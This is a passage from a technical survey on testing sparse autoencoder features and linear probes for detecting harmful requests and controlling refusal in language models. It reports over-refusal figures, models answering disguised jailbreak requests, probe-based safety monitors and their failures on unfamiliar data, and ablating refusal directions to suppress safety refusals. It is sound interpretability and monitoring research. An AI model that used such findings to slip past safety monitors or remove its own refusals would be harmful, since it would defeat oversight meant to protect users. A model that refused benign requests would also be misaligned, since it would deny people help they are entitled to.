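A single short label suits a feature badly when the feature responds to different things, so writing several descriptions can help. Karne points to PRISM, a 2025 method that gives each feature more than one description for this reason. Weng and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 10, how many unrelated concepts each description contained, and found that higher-rated descriptions tended to have lower correlation scores.

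Adding a second labelling model reveals less about a label's reliability than using different texts. Karne repeated the Serbian test with labels from Claude Sonnet and from Gemini Flash Lite, and at layer 53 the Cyrillic miss rates were 1.35 and 1.36 times the Latin ones. Both models' labels were based on much the same kind of text, so their agreement was weak evidence that the labels would hold for other kinds. When Joad and colleagues used three sets of prompts, one feature received three labels. Karne suggests drawing the examples from several languages, or marking features that behave inconsistently on equivalent texts.

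### Labels from output effects and from weights

Labels based on activating texts can miss what a feature does to the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead derive a feature's meaning from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without example texts. They list the input words whose vectors best match the feature's encoder, and so tend to activate the feature. They also list the output words that the feature's direction makes more likely, much like the "positive logits" on a Neuronpedia page.

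They count a feature as meaningful in this sense if its top output words look alike, have similar vectors in the model, and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. For example, one feature from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B qualifies because its top output words include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". Classifications by a separate language model largely matched these, with agreement averaging 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

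Liu and Deng then ablated qualifying features and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top word. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 points depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same position. Unlike a correlation score, this is direct evidence that the words describe an effect on the output.

The drawback is that only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 qualified based on their output words, and the share was lowest in the middle layers, where researchers often look for refusal. The exact figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection. A feature that contributes to a refusal by influencing later layers may have no recognisable output words. Word lists are therefore likely to work best for the wording of refusals in late layers, and less well for a judgement of harm.

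In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a label directly from a feature's direction. They add the direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and train its later layers to produce a description. The model never receives the texts on which the feature is active. After training, it can label a new feature without another search through a large collection of text.

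They had another language model judge whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreement was between 52% and 81% at layer 16, depending on the set of test features, and between 25% and 52% at layer 53. For the smallest model, agreement was 11% or less at the last layer tested.

A predicted label can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. Meng and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's labels vary considerably in reliability, so they used only the better-supported ones for training and testing. Even those came from activating texts. If Neuronpedia described a feature for apologies as "refusal", a model trained on that label could learn to repeat the mistake, which would raise its agreement score.

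## Comparing activations with refusals and with simpler detectors

A feature's label can pass every test on new text even if the feature predicts refusals poorly. To check this, researchers record the model's reply to each prompt and compare it with the feature's activation. They also need to know whether the feature does better than simpler detectors, such as a linear probe or a keyword list.

### Four groups of prompts

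The behavioural test sorts prompts into four groups by whether the request is harmful and whether the model refused it. Joad and colleagues built such a test set with 200 prompts, 50 in each group. They used it to measure the effects of changing a model's activations, but the same groups can be used to test a feature without changing anything. The table gives invented results for two features, showing the share of prompts in each group that activate each feature.

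| Group | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, answered | 90% | 10% |
| Benign, refused | 10% | 90% |
| Benign, answered | 5% | 5% |

Joad and colleagues' selection score uses only the top and bottom rows, so both features score 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The middle rows show that feature A tracks harm and feature B tracks refusal.

Two averages put numbers on this. Let $f$ be the share of a group on which the feature is active, with H and B for harmful and benign, and R and A for refused and answered:

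$$\text{harm contrast} = \frac{f_{HR} + f_{HA}}{2} - \frac{f_{BR} + f_{BA}}{2}$$

$$\text{refusal contrast} = \frac{f_{HR} + f_{BR}}{2} - \frac{f_{HA} + f_{BA}}{2}$$

Feature A has a harm contrast of 0.85 and a refusal contrast of 0.05, and feature B has the reverse. A feature active on 95% of the harmful, refused prompts and 5% of the prompts in each other group would score 0.45 on both contrasts and could reasonably be labeled "refusal of harmful requests".

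Both formulas give the four groups equal weight. In an ordinary sample the middle groups are usually small, which can make a harm feature look like a refusal feature. If a sample had 450 prompts in each of the top and bottom groups and 50 in each of the middle ones, Feature A would be active on 86.5% of all refused prompts and 13.5% of all answered ones, although it has almost no connection with refusal once harm is held constant. Reporting all four rates is therefore safer.

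The middle groups take some effort to collect. For benign refusals, Joad and colleagues used XSTest, a dataset that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Harmful requests that a model answers are easier to find, at least for small models. Yeo and colleagues gave the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, and both models answered about 70% of them.

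Disguised requests avoid plainly harmful words, so a feature for such words would be active on the refused group and inactive on the answered one, just like feature B. Disguised requests that the model refuses anyway can show whether a feature tracks the words or the refusal. On these requests, Yeo and colleagues' refusal features were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama than on plainly worded versions. On the disguised requests that the models answered, they were 73% and 40% weaker. The refusal features therefore tracked the models' behaviour much more than the disguise.

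Each model needs its own prompt groups, because models refuse different prompts. In one test, Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by Gemma's replies and reused the groups for Llama and Qwen. They caution that the Llama and Qwen results therefore don't compare each model with its own original behaviour.

Fifty prompts per group are enough to tell feature A from feature B, but too few to detect small differences in activation rate. If a feature is active on 45 of 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 79% to 96%.

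### Judging whether a reply is a refusal

Researchers decide which replies count as refusals by searching for stock phrases, using a trained classifier such as WildGuard, or having people read the replies. Human labels are an imperfect standard because annotators sometimes disagree. In Joad and colleagues' study, pairs of the three annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of replies. WildGuard matched the annotators' majority label on 89.5% of all replies and on 96.3% of those where all three agreed.

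Many disputed replies are clarifying questions or partial answers. When a prompt asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and WildGuard classified this as a refusal. Small changes in wording can produce such replies. The model refused on safety grounds to answer a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene, but asked for more detail when the question was vaguer. A judge that counts clarifying questions as refusals would put both prompts in the same group.

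Yeo and colleagues found that a reply without stock refusal phrases could still fail to do what the request asked. Llama Guard often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant replies. The researchers therefore used a HarmBench classifier that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request. Replies that neither refuse nor answer need their own category, because counting them as refusals or as answers would distort the refusal or answer rate.

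Judging errors distort small groups the most. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 1,000 benign prompts, and the judge mislabels 4% of refusals and 4% of answers. It will correctly label about 19 refusals but also label about 39 answers as refusals. Two-thirds of the "benign, refused" group would then be prompts that the model answered. Feature B, which is active on 90% of real benign refusals and 5% of benign answers, would appear to be active on only 33% of the group. Because of the judge's errors, a researcher might wrongly conclude that feature B doesn't track refusal. The easiest remedy is for people to read every reply in the smaller groups.

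The judge's errors can also make a feature look better than it is. If the judge searches for "I cannot" and the feature responds to the same phrase, the two will agree even on replies where both are wrong. Measuring the feature's activation before the reply begins avoids part of this problem, because the refusal's words are not yet in the text.

### Thresholds, recall and AUC

To use a feature as a detector, a researcher chooses a threshold and flags every prompt with an activation above it. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that are flagged.

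Suppose a feature activates with strengths of 9, 7, 6 and 2 on four harmful prompts, and 5, 3, 1 and 0 on four harmless ones.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5.5 | 75% | 0% |

A dashboard that highlights every non-zero activation effectively uses the threshold in the top row, which is the most sensitive and produces the most false alarms.

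The AUC introduced in the previous section summarises performance across all thresholds. In 14 of the 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmful prompt has the higher strength, so the AUC is 0.875. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can hide poor performance at the thresholds that matter. If 1% of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt and the other 99% score lower than every harmful prompt, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful prompt also flags at least 1% of the harmless ones.

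Researchers should set the threshold on prompts they don't use for the final test. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for a classifier built on SAE features, using 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts. The researchers first group identical and nearly identical prompts, so that no prompt in the test set has a close copy in the training set. They then choose the threshold on separate benign prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

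Even a carefully chosen threshold may not suit other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds for detecting harmful requests did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that merely sounded harmful. Anyone who reuses a published threshold therefore has to measure its false-positive rate on their own data.

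### When harmful requests are rare

As with the refusal-wording feature in the previous section, most alarms can be wrong when the target is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $q$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate will raise mostly false alarms. Among 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 requests. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged requests are harmful, or about 4.5%, so a reviewer would read about 22 flagged requests for each harmful one found.

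On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Most published tests use roughly balanced sets, so their results don't directly show how many false alarms a detector would raise in ordinary use.

Lowering the false-positive rate increases the share of alarms that are correct far more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would increase that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%. The next table keeps recall at 95%.

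| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |

Alarms should be more likely to be right when someone opens a dashboard because a conversation already seems suspicious. If one in ten such conversations involves a harmful request, about 84% of the alarms from the detector with a 2% false-positive rate would be right. This assumes that its false-positive rate stays at 2% for suspicious-looking conversations, which is optimistic because probes often flagged harmless requests that sounded harmful.

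### Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. They expected features to do better on data unlike the training set, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to rely on accidental patterns, such as punctuation, than one that can use every number in an activation.

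Their classifiers had to detect harmful intent. A harmful request kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak succeeded and the model answered, so a feature like A would do well on this test and one like B would not.

The researchers trained on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A detector that only recognised dangerous topics would misclassify these requests.

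There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from similar data and 3,850 unfamiliar examples. The unfamiliar examples came from different datasets, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. They also included two jailbreak prompts and two harmless instructions that did not appear in training.

The linear probe, applied to layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not separate even the training examples well. Classifiers that combined about 5 to 20 features came close to the linear probe on familiar data. They were clearly behind it on the unfamiliar data, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

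Part of the problem was the original SAEs' training text, which was ordinary text formatted as user prompts and included none of the chat model's replies. Training the SAEs further on real chat data closed about half the gap.

Another part was reconstruction error, the information that the SAE discards. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. On the unfamiliar data, the probe trained on real activations ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, compared with about 1 in 20 for the probe trained on reconstructions.

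Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the rest. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned it badly or missed it. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case using a small set of features doesn't in itself guard against them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

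The SAE features did help find faults in the data. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets appeared to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed such formatting differences before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe too. Without the features, the probe might have learned the same accidental pattern and done worse on unfamiliar data.

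These results come from an informal write-up on one model and one concept, but they agree with other work that Smith and colleagues cite. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers built on a few SAE features across a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely performed best. The exceptions were mainly cases where many labels were wrong or training examples were scarce. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE features did.

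### A reported advantage for SAE features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used three Gemma 2 models and tasks that included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic comments in several languages. For each text, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens. They set the feature to 1 if its total exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, then trained a simple classifier on these values.

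They compared this with a linear probe on the last token's activation and with TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Their measure was macro F1. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each class, here toxic and non-toxic, so poor results on a small class lower it as much as poor results on a large one. Gallifant and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for SAE features and conclude that these features generally perform better than both alternatives.

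The detailed results for toxic comments show a much smaller difference. These are the scores on the original, untranslated comments:

| Model and layer | SAE features | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Chat version, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Chat version, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
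| Chat version, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

Each method scores higher three times, and both average 0.768. SAE features did better in a separate comparison that varied the amount of training data, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.80 to 0.85 for linear probes.

The design also favours the SAE features because they include information from every token, while the linear probe uses only the last one. An insult in the middle of a long comment may barely affect the last token's activations. The SAE features' better scores could come from using all tokens, and a linear probe that did the same might match them.

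Much of the testing used held-out parts of the training datasets, which are easier to classify than the unfamiliar data Google DeepMind used. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on English comments and tested on other languages, scores were 15% to 20% lower than when they trained on the language being tested. They list robustness to new kinds of data as a question for future work.

These results also don't support relying on one labelled feature. The classifier had access to at least 16,384 features. When the researchers kept only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between classes, the best scores were lower, but the averages across languages and layers were slightly higher and more stable.

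### Refusal features on disguised requests

Yeo and colleagues also reported a large advantage for SAE features on unfamiliar prompts. They trained classifiers on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on new plain requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The classifier that used only the refusal features had an average accuracy of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the one that used the whole activation.

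For these numbers, Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as the correct output when the model had answered a disguised harmful request. They wanted to see whether the classifier followed the model's refusals, so a feature like B would score well. A detector of harmful intent would have to output "harmful" for those requests. The last column shows the scores with the rule reversed for the disguised requests.

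| Classifier | Plain requests | Disguised: classified as "harmless" | Disguised: classified as "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, whole activation | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Llama, whole activation | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama, refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Llama's linear probe would detect harm very well, since it flagged 97% of the disguised requests that had got past the model's safety training, while the refusal features would have flagged only 34%. The same experiment therefore supports using SAE features to track refusal and linear probes to detect harm.

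The comparison is also uneven as a test of refusal. Yeo and colleagues had already selected the features for their effect on refusal, while the linear probe was trained only on labels for harmful and harmless requests. On plain requests those labels largely coincide with refusal, so the probe could not learn to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. A fairer comparison would use a linear probe trained on refused and answered requests from all four groups, or simply the strength of each activation along the refusal direction.

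### Why the results differ

The three studies asked different questions and gave the competing methods different information.

| | Smith and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues | Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier should detect | harmful intent | toxic or unsafe text | refusal |
| SAE features used | 1 to 50 | all, 16,384 or more | 7 or 10 |
| Linear probe reads | strongest response or one fixed token | last token | best layer on validation data |
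| Hardest test | new datasets and jailbreaks | other languages | disguised requests |
| Better method | linear probe | SAE features, sometimes by very little | SAE features |

The choice of tokens matters more for some tasks than for others. Smith and colleagues found that searching the whole prompt was little better than reading the token that ends the user's message, where they suggest the model gathers information about harmfulness. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they took each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni's group later showed that this approach does not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

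The amount of training data can also decide the result. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compared two classifiers, trained on the same 900 prompts, that predict whether a model needs an outside tool to answer a question. The one using 151 selected inputs had an AUC of 0.934, while the one using all 94,720 numbers from the model's activations had an AUC of 0.880. The larger classifier scored 0.9998 on its training prompts, so it had largely memorised them.

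That classifier had about 105 inputs for every training example. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so Google DeepMind's linear probe had slightly fewer inputs than its 4,046 training examples. Limiting the number of inputs helps when examples are scarce, but helps less as examples become plentiful. The tool study is only indirect evidence about SAEs, since its selected inputs appear to be neurons and its task is unrelated to refusal.

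A fair comparison uses the same prompts, labels and tokens for each method, and a similar amount of tuning, because trying hundreds of features but only one linear probe favours the features.

### Keyword baselines

A detector that uses activations should also outperform one that uses only the words in the prompt. Otherwise, a feature labelled "harmful request" may do no more than a keyword list while taking more compute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests this for linear probes in four model families. The probes clearly outperformed a words-only detector on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

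In the same work, probes trained on a base model had a similar AUC on two later versions of it, one tuned for chat and one trained to reason, although the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Two directions 35 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.82. A probe can therefore still work after the model is trained further, but its threshold needs checking for each new dataset.

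The simplest version of this test for a dashboard feature is to train a word-counting classifier on the same labelled prompts, then apply both the feature and the classifier to the four groups. A good part of the test should be harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them.

### Probes in deployed monitoring

Developers' accounts from 2026 describe monitors built from probes on raw activations and from separate classifiers, neither of which needs a dictionary of SAE features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation, because they use activations the model computes anyway, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole text again.

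The probes' main weakness was unfamiliar data. Probes trained on short texts did not work reliably on long ones, which are common in real use. Training on long texts gave similar results to the researchers' other solutions but cost more than ten times as much. Google DeepMind's AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts therefore does not guarantee similar performance when the data changes in a different way, such as when inputs are much longer.

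*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers compared it with separate classifiers made from smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. They set every detector's threshold to block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This is much stricter than the 5% false-positive target in the study of SAE features above. The probe was nearly as resistant to attacks as the separate classifiers. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

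This makes a probe suitable as the first stage of a two-stage system. The probe screens every request, and a classifier that uses more compute checks only the ones the probe flags. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and both stages have 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the second stage would run on about 2,100 of every 100,000 requests.

If the two stages make independent errors, together they catch about 90% of harmful requests and flag 0.04% of harmless ones. About 69% of the final alarms would be correct, compared with 4.5% for one stage alone. If both stages made exactly the same errors, the second would remove no false alarms, and the share of correct alarms would stay at 4.5%.

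## Changing features to test whether they affect refusal

A feature can predict a model's refusals well without helping to cause them. A request for help with a burglary might activate one feature that later layers use to begin an apology and another that has no effect on the reply. If both are active before every refusal, comparing activations with replies gives them the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to change each feature while the model runs and check whether the replies change.

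Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured this gap on a task that researchers understand unusually well. GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with the name that has appeared only once. Munigety studied 15 SAE features that were far more active when one particular name was the right answer. The right name led the wrong one by an average of 3.73 points, and ablation lowered that lead by about 0.7. Even with all 15 features ablated at once, the model was right on 98% of the test prompts.

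The most selective features also tended to have the least effect, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and causal effect. If that figure covers only the 15 features, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The result comes from one small model and a task unrelated to refusal, but it is a good reason not to assume that the best detector in a dictionary is also the most influential feature. On unfamiliar names and reworded sentences, the features' effects shrank substantially even where the features activated as before. Researchers therefore need to repeat tests of influence on new prompts, just as they would when checking a feature's label.

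### Running the test

A full test of one feature, or of a small set, has five steps:

1. Choose prompts from the four groups in the previous section (harmful or benign, refused or answered), and add questions that test general knowledge and reasoning.
2. Record the unmodified model's replies. If the software replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, also record the replies with no feature edited, because reconstruction error can change them by itself.
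3. Amplify the feature at several strengths, starting within the range on its activation histogram. In a separate run, ablate it.
4. Repeat both runs with random features, equal in number and changed by the same amount.
5. Count the refusals of harmful prompts, the refusals of benign prompts, the replies that neither refuse nor answer, and the correct answers to the general questions.

Amplifying a feature shows whether it can push the model towards refusing, while ablating it shows whether the model depended on it for refusals it was already making. If either of two features is enough to produce a refusal, amplifying one will cause refusals, but ablating one won't prevent them because the other still produces them. Features may also have backups that are inactive at first. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until researchers suppress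 earlier refusal features. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, and it is no evidence on prompts where the feature was already inactive.

Matching the strength of the random features takes some care when researchers amplify several features together. A common method is to average the features' directions and add a multiple of the average to the activation. If $k$ directions each have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, their average has length

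$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}.$$

Ten random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so $c$ is about 0 and their average has a length of 0.32. Ten refusal features might have similar directions. If $c = 0.2$, their average has a length of 0.53, so adding the same multiple of it pushes the activation 1.7 times as far. Part of the difference between the two sets' effects would then come from the size of the push. Researchers can avoid this by scaling both averages to the same length. As a second control, Joad and colleagues used random vectors of length 1, which push at least as far as an average of unit-length directions.

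Comparing a feature set with one random set isn't enough, because some random features also affect refusal. A set chosen at random would have a larger effect than all of 19 other random sets 1 time in 20, and larger than all of 99 others 1 time in 100.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one effect

Joad and colleagues ran the amplification half of this test on features for all 11 of their categories of refusal and non-compliance. For each category, they averaged the directions of the ten features with the highest selection scores and added a multiple of that average while the model wrote its reply. The test set had 50 prompts from each of the four groups, so the unmodified model refused half the harmful prompts and half the benign ones.

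The table shows refusal rates after amplification for seven of the 11 kinds, in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

| Prompts used to choose the features | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, benign | Llama, harmful | Llama, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 97% | 59% | 98% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 97% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
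| Questions that treat the model as a person | 94% | 95% | 68% | 81% |
| Incomplete requests | 89% | 81% | 77% | 95% |
| Tasks beyond the model's ability | 71% | 65% | 97% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Across all 11 kinds, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of benign ones. Even the weakest set, for tasks beyond the model's ability, made Gemma refuse at least 15 of the 50 benign prompts that it had answered before. Random features had much weaker effects, so the features in these sets push the model towards refusal.

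However, amplifying a feature can support the "refusal" part of its label without confirming the specific reason the label gives. Features chosen on incomplete requests made Gemma refuse complete ones, and features chosen on impossible tasks made it refuse tasks it could do. Features labelled "malware requests" and "unsupported audio files" could therefore both pass this test even if their labels were swapped.

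Features chosen on requests for help with crimes led Llama to refuse 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, the opposite of what a detector of criminal requests should do. For 10 of the 11 feature sets, Llama refused a larger share of benign prompts than of harmful ones.

The strengths in the table are also high enough to hide differences between the sets. Once a model refuses nearly everything, a feature that increases refusal more for one kind of request looks the same as one that doesn't. Weaker amplification is more likely to reveal a difference, so the protocol above uses several strengths.

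The wording of the replies may still show which reason for refusal a feature represents. When Joad and colleagues amplified the 11 refusal directions computed from activations, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those for hate speech and crime produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. Anyone testing a label such as "refusal for lack of information" should therefore record the reason given in each reply as well as whether the model refused.

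Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal better than adding one. After the direction derived from safety refusals was removed, the models rarely refused on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, impossible to answer, beyond the models' abilities or addressed to them as if they were people. Joad and colleagues caution that some of the fall in safety refusals was to be expected, because they had chosen prompts that the model initially refused. They consider the remaining refusals more informative, since these must depend partly on something other than the removed direction.

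### Input features and output features

A feature is useful as an input feature if researchers can learn something about the text so far from its activity, and as an output feature if changing it alters the reply predictably. Some features are both. An automatic label based on activating texts describes only the input side. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Durmus and colleagues in which descriptions of the contexts that activate a feature did not reliably predict the effect of amplifying it.

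*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses an SAE with 32,768 features, 50 of which represent each activation. The refusal direction corresponds to seven features associated with a style of speech, including hedging, official language, politeness, the first person and apology. The hedging feature best distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. But the causal effect comes from the word that opens the refusal, and only the fourth-best feature promotes that word. That feature's top output words are forms of "as" in English and Chinese, presumably because refusals often begin with phrases such as "As an AI".

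In this SAE, the hedging feature is better for detecting refusals and the feature for "as" is better for changing them, but a dashboard could reasonably label both "refusal".

An output feature doesn't need to promote refusal words directly. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the feature with the largest estimated influence on refusal for a prompt about hugging was one for sexual content. That feature responds to a topic and affects the reply through later layers, so a list of its promoted words might contain nothing that suggests refusal. The five-step test therefore counts whole replies, although looking at promoted words is much faster.

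### The cost of amplifying one refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues measured what else changes when researchers amplify a refusal feature. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already had extensive safety training, and an SAE with 24,576 features that reads the residual stream after the sixth layer. They started with a single refusal of a request for petrol bomb instructions and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two of its tokens. They then amplified candidates on 250 prompts from the WildGuard dataset and selected the one that increased refusals of unsafe prompts most strongly and consistently.

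The main tests held this feature at a strength of 10 or 12 while the model ran. The last column of the table shows a much simpler alternative, an instruction telling the unmodified model to consider safety before replying.

| Measure | Unmodified | Strength 10 | Strength 12 | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
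| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The feature clearly affects refusal well beyond the single request that led to its discovery. It made the model more resistant to both single harmful prompts and attacks that develop over a conversation. But at a strength of 10, refusals of safe WildGuard prompts rose by 35 percentage points, slightly more than the 32-point rise for unsafe ones. At 12, refusals rose by 62 points for safe prompts and 38 for unsafe ones, partly because refusals of unsafe prompts started at 58% and had less room to rise.

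The fall in general ability is harder to explain. At a strength of 12, the model scored only 36% on MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. Over-refusal can't account for this, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the model refused a benchmark question. They suggest that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought.

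The size of the change could also explain the lower MMLU score. Holding a feature at a high strength on ordinary text puts the model into states it seldom reaches normally, and later layers may process these states poorly, whatever the feature represents. Holding random features at the same strength would help to separate the two explanations. If that lowered the score just as much, the damage would not be specific to refusal.

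The safety instruction gave a lower average success rate for multi-turn attacks than changing the feature did, and it barely affected scores on the general tests. However, it raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts by only 11 points and caused more refusals of safe XSTest prompts than the feature did. The experiment is good evidence that the feature influences refusal, but changing the feature also reduced general ability, which is a serious drawback for a developer hoping to make a model safer.

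O'Brien and colleagues say a feature "mediates" refusal if changing it reliably changes refusal. The feature may have more than one meaning, and other features may have the same effect. In their figure, five features active during the original refusal meet this definition, while several others active on the same tokens do not.

### Using one feature to reduce over-refusal

Amplifying a different kind of feature can make a model refuse less often when it shouldn't refuse at all. In 2025, Deng, Nie and colleagues, in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, added the directions of individual SAE features to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version and measured how often it then gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. They sorted the features by these two effects alone:

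- Refusal triggers led to frequent refusals of harmless requests. Many of these features concerned politics, blame or other negative and sensitive subjects.
- Safe-compliance features led to few harmful answers and few unnecessary refusals. These were mostly features for sentence structure.
- Harmful-compliance features led to the most harmful answers. Their labels mentioned such things as symbols, special characters and text in languages other than English.

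The labels in the last two groups have no obvious connection with refusal. A search for "refusal" or "harm" would have missed nearly all of these features, although changing them altered the model's refusals. They could be output features whose labels don't describe their effects. Or adding almost any direction may disturb refusal a little, so that a search through thousands of features finds some with a favourable effect. Results on prompts not used to select the features can rule out chance, but they don't explain why a feature for sentence structure would affect refusal.

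Deng and colleagues tested the safe-compliance features on benchmarks for over-refusal, safety and general ability. They report that changing a single feature reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety and general ability, and that it did better than earlier methods that edit the whole activation. This result differs sharply from the losses in Phi-3 Mini, but the two interventions had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues chose a feature because it could cause refusals, while Deng and colleagues chose features with low rates of both harmful answers and over-refusal, which excludes many features with bad side effects.

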